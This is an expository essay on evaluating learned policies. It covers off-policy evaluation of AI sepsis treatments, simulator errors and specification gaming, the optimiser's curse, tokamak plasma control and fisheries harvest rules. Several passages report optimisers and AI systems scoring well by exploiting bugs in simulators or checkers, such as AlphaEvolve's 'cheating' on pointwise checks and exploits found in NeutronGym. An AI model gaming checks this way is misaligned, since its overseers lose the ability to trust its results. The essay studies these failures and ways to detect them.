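Gottesman and colleagues used a simpler count, the number of patients with a weight above zero. They trained a sepsis policy on records from a Boston hospital and tested it on 3,855 other patients from the same database. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging about 15 hours instead of about 52. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state gave only 167 patients a weight above zero.

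With so few matches, the estimates could be absurd. One version of weighted importance sampling gave its best score to a policy of never treating anyone. The score counted only patients who had received neither of the two treatments, and doctors had mostly left them untreated because they were less ill. A large enough database would include a few very sick untreated patients, whose enormous weights would pull the score down, but a real database may not include any.

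### Filling the gaps with a model

A *model-based* estimator uses the records to build a model of how patients respond to treatment, then runs the new policy in the model. It uses every patient's record, so its estimates vary much less. It assumes the model is accurate for the actions the new policy takes, including ones doctors rarely took.

This assumption failed badly in experiments by Gottesman and colleagues. On their scale, the doctors' policy scored about 30, and a policy under which every patient survived a stay of average length would have scored about 50. The model estimated the learned policy's score at about 70, which would have required every patient to survive and leave in about half the usual time.

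A *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the records to correct it. Suppose a model predicts that 90 of the 100 patients in the first example would survive if they all received the drug. For the 20 who did receive it, the model predicts 18 survivors, but only 15 survived. Each of these patients has a weight of 5, so the shortfall of 3 becomes 15, and the corrected estimate is 90 − 15 = 75. The estimator needs only the model or the weights to be right, because the correction removes the model's error if the weights are right, and mistakes in the weights have little effect if the model is right and its errors average out to zero.

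But the correction also needs overlap. If nobody received the drug, there are no errors to measure, and the estimate is just the model's prediction. Gottesman and colleagues found that a doubly robust estimator gave their learned policy a higher value than the doctors', but some of the model's overestimation had carried over into that result. The apparent advantage disappeared when they used an estimator without a model.

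### Hidden confounding

All these methods assume that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes. Any such influence missing from the records is called a *hidden confounder*.

Suppose 200 patients look identical in the records, but a doctor at the bedside can see that 100 of them are severely ill. A drug lowers everyone's risk of death by ten percentage points, from 50% to 40% for the severely ill and from 20% to 10% for the rest. Doctors give it to 90 of the severely ill patients and 10 of the others. Of the 100 treated patients, 37 die (36 severely ill and 1 other). Of the 100 untreated patients, 23 die (5 severely ill and 18 others).

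Importance sampling would estimate a death rate of 37% if all patients received the drug and 23% if none did. The true rates are 25% and 35%, so following the estimates would mean withholding a drug that helps everyone. A model built from the same records would make the same mistake. The doubly robust correction would not fix it, because it checks the model against those records, and the model's predictions already match them. Adding more patients would reduce the random error in the estimates but not the bias.

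Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that a database includes every confounder. People who know the disease have to judge whether anything important is missing.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to find a better sepsis treatment in old records is the AI Clinician. Sepsis causes low blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels). They disagree about how much of each to give, and when. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning to choose both doses every four hours.

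The researchers developed the system on 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. The system sorted patients into 750 states based on 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. It could choose among five dose levels for each of two treatments, which made 25 possible actions. It received 100 points if a patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. The researchers trained 500 versions and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit.

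In the test data, weighted importance sampling gave the AI's policy a median value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. The AI recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and recommended vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the AI's recommendations. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* told the public that the system had matched or beaten the doctors' decisions 98% of the time.

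Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's creators, had described weaknesses in both kinds of evidence months earlier, using a similar policy. Weighted importance sampling could favour a policy of never treating anyone. The team also plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose a policy recommended. Deaths were lowest where the gap was zero, but the plots looked much the same for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the recommended doses were small compared with what the sickest patients received, so the patients with large gaps were mainly those who were very sick.

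In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues noticed the same problem in the original paper's results. In most of the 500 versions, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' policy. The researchers then built their own version of the system, which recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Their explanation was that a policy can score higher by disagreeing with the doctors on the hardest cases, because those patients are then left out of the calculation.

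Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this was a different model, trained on only 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and that one patient proves nothing. They were right about that. They also pointed out that their system recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave, so its score could not have come simply from leaving patients untreated. They added that the system was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device.

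Their defence of the score itself is weaker. They had allowed the AI to choose only actions that doctors took fairly often, and in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of patients had received the recommended one. This ensures that some records match the AI's recommendation at each decision, but not that any match it over a whole series of decisions. Doctors' fluid doses were close to the recommended ones about 36% of the time. If each match were independent of the last, only about 3 of the 79,073 test patients would have received the recommended fluids ten times in a row. Matches probably cluster in certain patients, so the real number may be higher, but those patients are unlikely to be typical. To use more of the records, the researchers scored a softened version of the policy that took other actions 1% of the time. This gives every record some weight, though usually very little after a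 few mismatches.

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) presents another sepsis system but rejects off-policy evaluation as too unreliable for judging it.

Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) describes a more basic error. Shengpu Tang and colleagues found that most papers on reinforcement learning for sepsis over the past decade, including their own, had misaligned events in time, so that a system sometimes used a later event to predict an earlier one. Jeter and colleagues had given an example. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and recovers after a vasopressor, all within four hours, the summary for that period may show normal pressure and a dose of vasopressor. A program could then learn to give the drug to patients whose blood pressure is normal. Test data with the same misalignment would hide the problem.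 In Tang's simulations, the flawed systems recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and did not change mortality, while corrected ones reduced it by 8–10%.

Clinical trials provide a more direct test. In *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) studied 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, in which blood pressure stays low despite fluids. They randomly assigned patients to receive less fluid and earlier vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. The trial tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, not the individual doses it would have chosen. The result still makes a large benefit from that general direction less likely.

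The AI Clinician has also moved closer to clinical use. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* sets out a study in four British intensive care units to check that the software runs reliably in real time. The registry entry *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), last updated in February 2023, lists a planned enrolment of 64. This kind of study can show whether the software works on a ward, but not whether it helps patients live longer.

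### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock first with the vasopressor norepinephrine, and may then add a second, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of when to start vasopressin. They trained a system on 3,608 patients in California to make that decision each hour, then tested it on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Overlap is much easier to achieve with two options than with 25.

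The system would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the system's, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

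The researchers tested this result more thoroughly than was usual in earlier work. They calculated that a hidden confounder could fully explain it if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46%, which is not a high threshold. The records lacked the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control, and either might have an effect that large. The link with mortality was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour periods, gave every part of the reward the same weight, or placed somewhat less value on later rewards.

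Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, raise a problem with the reward used to train the system. The system lost 20 points if the patient died and gained 1 point each time the norepinephrine dose fell, so about 20 reductions could cancel out a death. Vasopressin tends to reduce the need for norepinephrine, so a policy that starts it early could earn these points whether or not more patients survive. Kalimouttou and colleagues did check mortality separately, but they had not trained the system on survival alone.

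In October 2026, a large trial tested the timing directly. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that hospitals treated 3,959 patients under one of two strategies, adding vasopressin at either a low or a high dose of other vasopressors. Among the patients whose care was most likely to differ, 68% received vasopressin under the early strategy and 43% under the late one. They started it at median doses of the other vasopressors of 0.14 and 0.34, a slightly larger gap than the one between the AI system and doctors in the earlier study. After 28 days, 31.8% of patients had died under the early strategy and 33.0% under the late one. The unadjusted odds of death were about 5% lower under the early strategy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

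The trial did not test the AI system's rule, which also depends on factors such as organ failure and the time since shock began, so the rule may still identify patients who benefit from early vasopressin. But the simplest lesson from the 2025 study, that doctors should start vasopressin earlier and in more patients, now has little support. Murray and colleagues had urged caution before the trial's results were released, because the claimed benefit was larger than earlier randomised trials of such drugs suggested.

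### Staying close to the records

Lack of overlap also causes trouble when a system is learning. A program that chooses the action with the highest estimated value will tend to choose actions whose value it has overestimated, and the worst overestimates usually come from actions with few records. Gottesman and colleagues saw their programs recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried on them, looked better.

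*Pessimistic offline learning* counters this by lowering the estimated value of actions that the records cover poorly. "Offline" means the program learns only from existing records. One simple version subtracts a penalty of 0.5/√n from the estimated survival rate, where n is the number of patients who received the treatment. If 320 of 400 patients survived with treatment A, its score is 0.80 − 0.025 = 0.775. If all four patients who received treatment B survived, its score is 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the program chooses A. If 16 patients had received B and all survived, B would score 0.875 and the program would choose it instead.

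Other versions do this less directly. In 2019, Scott Fujimoto and colleagues restricted a program to actions similar to those in its data. In 2020, Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions that the program scores highly but that are rare in the data. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) makes a similar trade-off when a system chooses a treatment, instead of during training.

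The penalty makes a policy safer and easier to evaluate, but it applies equally to good and bad ideas that nobody has tried. Given the pond wardens' records from the first section, a pessimistic program would follow the wardens' habit and miss the better policy of clearing every spring. A Go program that penalised moves that were rare in human games would probably have rejected move 37.

A pessimistic program can still propose a new strategy. If one doctor handles the first day of sepsis unusually well and another handles the second day well, the program can combine the two into a treatment plan that no single doctor has followed. Gottesman and colleagues recommend using records in roughly this way, to find the best of the decisions that doctors have already made. They do not expect a program to discover an amazing, untried treatment in old data.

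Pessimism also does not protect against hidden confounding. In the example with 200 patients, half received the drug and half did not, so both options have plenty of records and the same small penalty. The program would still choose to withhold the drug.

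## How much does success in a simulator prove?

Past records are of little use for judging a strategy nobody has followed. A *simulator*, a computer model of the world used to train or test policies, can run any policy thousands of times, including one that would be dangerous to try or would take a century in a real forest. But a program that searches for high scores cannot distinguish a good strategy from one that scores well because the simulator is wrong.

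### High scores that came from errors

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to use an *evolutionary algorithm* to develop software for stopping aircraft that land on a carrier. Such an algorithm makes random changes to a set of candidates, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats the process many times. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, explain that the programs were creating forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator treated zero force as no strain on the plane or the pilot, and gave a perfect score to braking that would have wrecked a real aircraft.

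In another case, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that could swim. His simulator calculated their motion in small time steps, with a slight error in each. The errors hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but they built up when something moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, which gave them energy from nothing and shot them through the water.

Fixing one error in a simulator may just lead the search to the next. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Its solution put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists who had supplied the energy model corrected it, but the next search broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

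A similar problem arose at Google, though the outcome was better. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) had a language model write and rewrite code for three-dimensional solar structures. A simulator calculated how much energy each would collect in Boston on 21 June. The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels had nothing holding them up. A coding agent added a check that every panel connects to the ground, directly or through other panels. The next search produced overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. The simulator traced light only at separate points, so rays could pass through solid material and several panels could collect the same light.

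After further patches, the best design collected 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel and 2.9% more than an open cube with the same panel area, which people had designed by 2012. The original fourfold gain had become a small improvement on an existing idea, and even that improvement exists only in a simulator that covers one summer day and direct sunlight.

Mathematicians have met the same problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in experiments with AlphaEvolve, in which the program exploited gaps in its checker. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the checker tests it only at selected points, the program can propose one that dips below zero between them. Software that verifies controllers avoids this gap by checking whole intervals.

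These stories show how such failures happen but not how often, since Lehman and colleagues picked the best of 90 submissions. Ding and Do's *NeutronGym* (2026) gives a better idea of how common the problem is, because they looked for it in their own work. They built a simulated environment in which AI systems design instruments that direct beams of neutrons, then tried to exploit every part of the scoring before they trusted it. They found nine ways to score without designing anything, including a simple rule that copied numbers from the task description. They now reject a set of tasks if a fixed answer or a copying rule can solve too many of them.

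People noticed most of these exploits because the results looked absurd. Absurdity is an unreliable test for strategies that no human would have conceived, since the good ones may look absurd too. Lehman and colleagues also describe a program that solved a signal-routing problem with what seemed to be too few rules. Its developers expected to find a bug, so they tested the program on every possible input, and it was right every time. It had made clever use of the order in which the computer applied the rules. Most real problems have too many possible inputs for people to test them all.

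Testing on real equipment removes the simulator's errors but leaves a related problem. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip and scored every candidate on the chip itself. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one using 100 of the chip's cells and no clock, which many people thought impossible. By about generation 4,100, it did so perfectly.

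Only 32 of the cells mattered. A few of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. They probably affected neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but made occasional errors when the chip was hotter or colder. Its score also fell by about 7% on a different part of the same chip, though another 100 generations of evolution produced a circuit that worked perfectly there.

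The circuit really could tell the signals apart, unlike the aircraft brake, whose success was an illusion. But it had come to depend on conditions that nobody had thought to list. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Researchers tried to evolve a circuit that generates a steady signal and instead got a radio receiver, which scored well by amplifying radio waves from nearby computers.

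### The optimiser's curse

A simulator can also give misleading scores even when it has no bugs and its estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that if people choose the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high. The top option is usually a good one whose score was also raised by chance.

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 strategies whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulator's estimate of each one includes an independent error that follows the same curve, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best estimate averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. True values and errors contribute equally to the spread, so on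 average half of the best estimate is error, and the true value of the winning strategy averages only about 2.3.

Choosing the winner is still sensible, because 2.3 is far better than the average of 0, but it is a mistake to expect 4.6. Searching more candidates widens the gap between the estimate and the true value. With a million candidates, the best estimate averages about 6.9 and its true value about 3.4.

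Even with only three equally good options, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 of the error's standard deviation, on average. The gap shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error that had understated the gap. When the true values were one standard deviation apart, the average gap was 0.54, not 0.22.

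One remedy is *fresh evaluation*, which means scoring the winner again with data or random events that played no part in choosing it. In the example with 1,000 strategies, the new estimate would average 2.3, as long as its error is independent of the first one. Running the same simulator again may not make the errors independent. Suppose half the variance of the error comes from chance events in each run, and half from lasting flaws in the simulator that favour some strategies. The estimate from a second run with new random events would then average about 3.4. This is lower than 4.6 but still well above 2.3, because the flaws that helped the strategy win would help it again.

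The other remedy, *shrinkage*, moves each estimate towards the average of all the candidates. The estimate's distance from the average is multiplied by this fraction:

variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the error)

In the example the fraction is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, so 4.6 becomes 2.3. People rarely know these variances in advance, but they can estimate them from the scores of all the candidates together. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that this is the idea behind the hierarchical Bayesian analysis Smith and Winkler used.

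Shrinkage can change the ranking only if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose an exotic strategy has an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 3, and a familiar one has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25. The exotic strategy's estimate shrinks to 4 × 1/4 = 1, and the familiar one's to 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6, so the familiar one is the better choice. More testing would reduce the exotic strategy's error variance, and it would then be the better choice if its estimate stayed near 4.

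Neither remedy helps much against a serious bug. Suppose an error like the one in the aircraft simulator adds 50 points to the score of one of the 1,000 strategies. That strategy will certainly win. Running the simulator again will add the same 50 points, and halving the score will still leave about 25, although the strategy's true value is on average 0. Shrinkage works well for many modest errors that follow roughly a bell curve, but a bug produces one enormous error that the search is very likely to find.

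### How small errors add up

A simulator that is nearly right at every step can still be badly wrong about the long run. The *simulation lemma* bounds this long-run error.

Suppose a policy earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and later rewards count for less. With a *discount factor* of 0.99, a reward one step ahead counts for 99% of its value, a reward two steps ahead for 99% of that, and so on. The highest possible total is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the classic form of the lemma:

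|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

V is the policy's real value, V̂ is its value in the simulator, and γ is the discount factor. ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward at any step. ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, measured by summing the absolute differences over all possible next states.

Suppose a healthy forest really has a 98% chance of staying healthy and a 2% chance of declining, but the simulator uses 99% and 1%. The simulator has misplaced 1% of the probability, which counts once for each state in the sum, so ε_T is 0.02. If the rewards are exactly right, the bound is 0.99 × 0.02/(2 × 0.01²) = 99. The bound therefore guarantees only that a policy scoring a perfect 100 in the simulator will score at least 1 in reality. Someone who calls this a 1% error and uses 0.01 for ε_T gets half this bound, 49.5.

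Lobel and Parr show that the classic bound is too pessimistic. Its proof lets the simulator misplace another 1% of the probability at every step without end, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. They derive a tighter bound:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

In the forest example this gives about 50 instead of 99. Nobody can improve on it without knowing more about the system, because some systems reach it exactly. For example, suppose a lake earns 1 point for every year it stays clear. In the simulator it stays clear forever and earns 100. In reality it has a 1% chance each year of turning permanently murky, after which it earns nothing, so its expected total is about 50. A simulator built from 30 years of records could easily miss this risk, because the lake has a 74% chance of staying clear for all 30 years.

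The guarantee is weaker when a program uses the simulator to find the strategy. The simulator may overrate the strategy the program chooses and underrate a better one, so the chosen strategy could fall short of the best real one by up to twice the bound. Even with the tighter bound, that shortfall could be about 99.5 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

The size of the error is also harder to know for a new strategy. A simulator may show a 1% error when compared with past records, but those records come from the old policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma for simulators learned from data, in which the bound depends on the model's error on the data and on how far the new policy departs from the one that produced them.

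The lemma describes the worst case, and many systems behave much better because a policy can correct errors as they arise. In the earlier example of a controller, a machine's drift x became 1.2x + u at each step, and the rule u = −0.7x halved it. Suppose the simulator uses the factor 1.2 but the true factor is 1.3. A controller that measures the drift and applies the rule at every step leaves 0.6x instead of 0.5x, and less than 1% of the drift remains after ten steps. If someone instead works out all ten corrections in the same simulator and applies them without measuring the drift, it grows to 1.7 times its original size after ten steps, because no feedback corrects for the simulator's error.

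### Training and testing in several simulators

When developers don't know exactly how the world works, they can train a policy in many slightly different simulators. In *domain randomisation*, the training program picks values for uncertain quantities, such as friction, sensor noise or delays, from a chosen range at the start of each simulated run. A policy that depends on one exact value will do badly in most runs, so training favours policies that work across the range.

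Thompson proposed a version of this with real hardware. Each circuit would run on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and would be scored on its performance across all of them. Thompson thought this had a good chance of producing circuits that work on any chip of the same type, but warned that success was not certain, because the circuits could not be tested under every combination of conditions as they evolved.

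Randomisation protects only against the kinds of variation someone thought to include. Google's team could have varied the sunlight and the panels' reflectivity in every run, and the search would still have found floating panels, because none of those simulators would have required anything to hold the panels up.

A *model ensemble* is a group of models, often neural networks trained on the same records from different random starting points. Developers can treat disagreement among the models as a warning and penalise policies that lead to situations where the models disagree. This can work well when a policy takes a learned model far from its training data. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained inside a neural network's imitation of the video game *Doom*. The program found a way of moving that, in some runs, stopped the monsters from ever firing,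 which would not have worked in the real game. Several networks would probably have made different mistakes in such an unusual situation, and their disagreement could have exposed the error.

An ensemble cannot reveal a mistake that all its models share. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1, made up of a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.6 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.8. Averaging ten models reduces the standard deviation to √(0.6² + 0.8²/10), or about 0.65, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.6. The disagreement between the models reflects only the independent part, so it would be no greater if the shared part were ten times as large.

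Testing on a simulator built by another team is a stronger check, especially against programming errors. A second team is unlikely to let the same force roll over to zero. But agreement between the two simulators can be weaker evidence than it seems, since both teams may have learned from the same textbooks, fitted their models to the same data and left out the same process because nobody had measured it.

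Some checks do not need a second simulator. The optics in the instruments that Ding and Do studied can redirect neutrons but cannot pack them more densely than the source does, which limits the beam's intensity. For some tasks, their system rejects any design that exceeds this limit by more than 10%. This check works even if every available simulator has the same bug. Solar structures have a similar limit, since the panels cannot collect more light than enters the space around them. An exploit that stays below the limit will still pass, however. Ding and Do derived a limit for only two of their six families of tasks, and few goals outside physics have one this firm.

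### Controlling plasma in a tokamak

In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported one of the clearest successes in moving a policy from a simulator to the real world. A *tokamak* is a doughnut-shaped vessel for nuclear fusion research. Its magnetic coils hold a plasma, a gas of charged particles, hotter than the core of the Sun. DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* explains that the plasma is unstable, so a controller has to adjust the coils' voltages thousands of times a second to keep the plasma from touching the vessel's walls.

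Engineers usually estimate the shape of a tokamak's plasma from sensor readings and use several separate controllers to correct it. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced this with a single neural network that directly sets the voltages of the magnetic coils. The network takes in 90 observations of the plasma, according to Axios' *This AI can control the fuel for fusion energy* (2022). The researchers trained it entirely in a simulator, then ran it without further training on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. It held the plasma in conventional and more unusual shapes, including a "snowflake", and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

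This was possible because the simulator used physical equations for how currents in the coils create magnetic fields and how those fields push on the plasma. These equations also hold for shapes that nobody has tried, so the simulator did not need records of similar plasmas. A model fitted only to past experiments would have had much less relevant information when the network tried something new.

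Researchers can also compare such simulators with measurements of real failures. *Praxist* (2026) describes a simulation based on MAST-U, a British tokamak, in which uncontrolled plasma runs away vertically at rates that match those measured on the real machine. This is a better test than checking the simulator only on controlled plasmas.

Feedback helped too, because the controller measured the plasma thousands of times a second, so small errors in the simulator had little time to build up. The researchers could also find out within seconds whether a policy worked, then try again.

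In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) report that the 2022 controller had limited accuracy, tended to settle slightly away from the target and needed long training for each new task. They changed the training and the network design, and new experiments on TCV confirmed the improvements they had seen in simulation.

Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to other tokamaks. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) uses it to control the plasma's height. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) combines several of the safeguards described above on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego that is larger than TCV. The researchers trained a controller in one simulator, randomly removing sensor readings so that it would not rely on any one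 of them. They then compared it with the tokamak's existing controller in an independent simulator before running it on the machine.

Controlling a plasma's rotation has proved harder to simulate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) used an ensemble of models, and the controller followed its targets noticeably better in simulation than on the real tokamak. This was partly because the simulated measurements were smoother than those available during an experiment, and partly because the models left out the delay between a command and its effect. Adding more models with the same omission would not have revealed the problem. The controller still made coordinated adjustments on the real machine, so the transfer partly worked.

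A harder test will come from SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building to produce more fusion power than it takes to sustain the reaction. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a partnership with the company and has developed a simulator, TORAX, that covers a wider range of physics. Before SPARC runs, nobody can check a simulator against measurements from the machine, but the developers can rely on equations that researchers have tested on other tokamaks. Developers of fishery models have much less to rely on, because the equations for how fish breed and die are uncertain.

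## What happens when a learned fishing policy is put to the test?

Fisheries managers often write their policies as formulas, so researchers can try a learned policy and a human one on the same simulated fish and compare the catches. Such a formula, called a *harvest control rule*, turns an estimate of a fish stock into a limit on fishing. The limit may be a quota in tonnes or an *exploitation rate*, the share of the stock that people may catch in a year.

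Suppose a bay can support 1,000 tonnes of fish. In the simplest standard model, the stock grows each year by r × X × (1 − X/K), where X is its present size, K is the most the bay can support, and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. With K = 1,000 and r = 0.4, growth is greatest at 500 tonnes, where the stock gains 100 tonnes a year.

A *constant escapement* rule leaves the same amount of fish in the water every year. Here the manager would let the stock grow from 500 tonnes to 600 and then allow a catch of 100, but would close the fishery in any year when the stock was below 500. A *constant-rate* rule takes the same share of the stock every year. Taking one sixth also gives 100 tonnes from a stock of 600, but it still allows 80 tonnes after a bad year leaves only 480. A *precautionary* rule of the kind the Canadian government recommends bans fishing below a lower limit, allows the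 full rate above an upper limit, and raises the rate linearly in between. With limits of 200 and 400 tonnes and a full rate of one sixth, a stock of 300 tonnes is fished at half the full rate, for a catch of 25 tonnes.

### Testing a rule on many models of the sea

A rule that looks sensible may work badly when surveys are inaccurate or the stock behaves unexpectedly. Fisheries scientists therefore first test rules in simulators, a process called *management strategy evaluation*. ICCAT's *Specifications for MSE Trials for North Atlantic Albacore* lists its three components: candidate rules, measures for scoring them, and *operating models*, which simulate the fish and the fishery under different hypotheses.

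In each simulated year, an operating model produces survey data with realistic errors. The candidate rule uses these data to set a quota, without ever receiving the true size of the stock. A simulated fleet then catches the fish, and the remaining stock breeds and grows. Scientists repeat this cycle for several simulated decades. They do so in every operating model because they do not know which model's hypothesis is right.

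The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) used this process for Atlantic bluefin tuna, which has an eastern and a western stock that mix at sea. The work began in 2013, and ICCAT adopted a rule in 2022. According to ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2026), each stock had to have at least a 60% chance of being large enough and not overfished, and less than a 15% chance of falling below a danger level. Within those limits, the rule had to allow the largest possible catch without raising a quota by more than 20% or cutting it by more than 35% at a time. The adopted rule takes a weighted average of ten indices of abundance, smooths it over recent years and applies a fixed harvest rate.

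One of the rules it beat used two neural networks, which Carruthers (2021), in *Training an A.I. CMP for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*, trained on simulated data from 96 operating models to estimate the amount of tuna in the western and eastern areas. A simple formula then set the quotas. ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2022) reports that this rule did well on several measures but lacked a clear relationship between the data and the quota, and had difficulty meeting the targets for safety and stock size. Because the rule had both problems, ICCAT's choice does not show how managers would treat an opaque rule that met every target.

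All 96 models may be wrong, so ICCAT also agreed on an "exceptional circumstances" clause. It applies if the stock or the fishery is outside the range of plausible states in the models, if the data the rule needs are missing or no longer suitable, or if catches exceed the quota. Scientists check for these conditions every year. Under a draft of ICCAT's measure, the commission will adopt the quotas the rule produces unless the scientists find one of these conditions. According to NOAA Fisheries, the US government's fisheries agency, the protocol also sets out in advance what managers will do in that case.

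The scientists found no exceptional circumstances in 2023 or 2024, but in 2025 they could not agree on whether there were any. A new genetic method had estimated the number of adults in the western stock from how often samples contained close relatives. When the scientists fitted the models to this estimate, the median estimate of the western stock's size in 2016 rose from about 0.7 of its target to about 1.0 (ICCAT, 2025). This was good news about the tuna, but it also suggested that the models used to choose the rule had been wrong about the western stock. In March 2026 the scientists were still discussing how to build the genetic results into future models (ICCAT, *Report of the 2026 First Intersessional Meeting*, 2026).

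Meanwhile, ICCAT had set new quotas for 2026 to 2028. ICCAT (2025) describes them as based on the rule and gives the western quota as 3,081.6 tonnes, an increase of 13%. According to an EU statement, the rule's output was 2,568 tonnes and ICCAT set the quota 20% higher. The 13% increase implies an earlier quota of about 2,730 tonnes, so following the rule would have cut the quota by about 6%. The new stock estimate may justify a larger catch, but adding 20% to the rule's output is a different policy from the rule ICCAT adopted.

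In a similar position, scientific advisers to CCSBT, the commission that manages southern bluefin tuna, concluded that an unusually high catch-rate estimate for 2025 was an exceptional circumstance. The commission noted their conclusion when it set quotas for 2027 to 2029.

### A learned policy for walleye

Management strategy evaluation compares only proposed rules, so it cannot show what people are missing if nobody thinks of a good rule or the law does not allow it, as Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*. They used reinforcement learning to search a wider range of rules. They studied walleye, a freshwater fish popular with anglers, in about 30 lakes in Alberta, Canada, where managers limit the total catch.

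The simulator divides the fish into 20 age classes. Each year some fish die naturally, anglers catch some, and the rest move up a class. The number of young fish depends on the total weight of spawning adults and is multiplied by a random factor. This factor is usually close to 1, but each year there is a 2.5% chance (about once in 40 years) of a *recruitment pulse*, when the factor is between 10 and 30. A pulse produces a very large *cohort*, a group of fish born in the same year.

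A manager in this simulator learns about the fish only from a yearly net survey, which measures the total weight, or *biomass*, of the fish the nets can catch. Some policies also use the mean weight of those fish. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10%.

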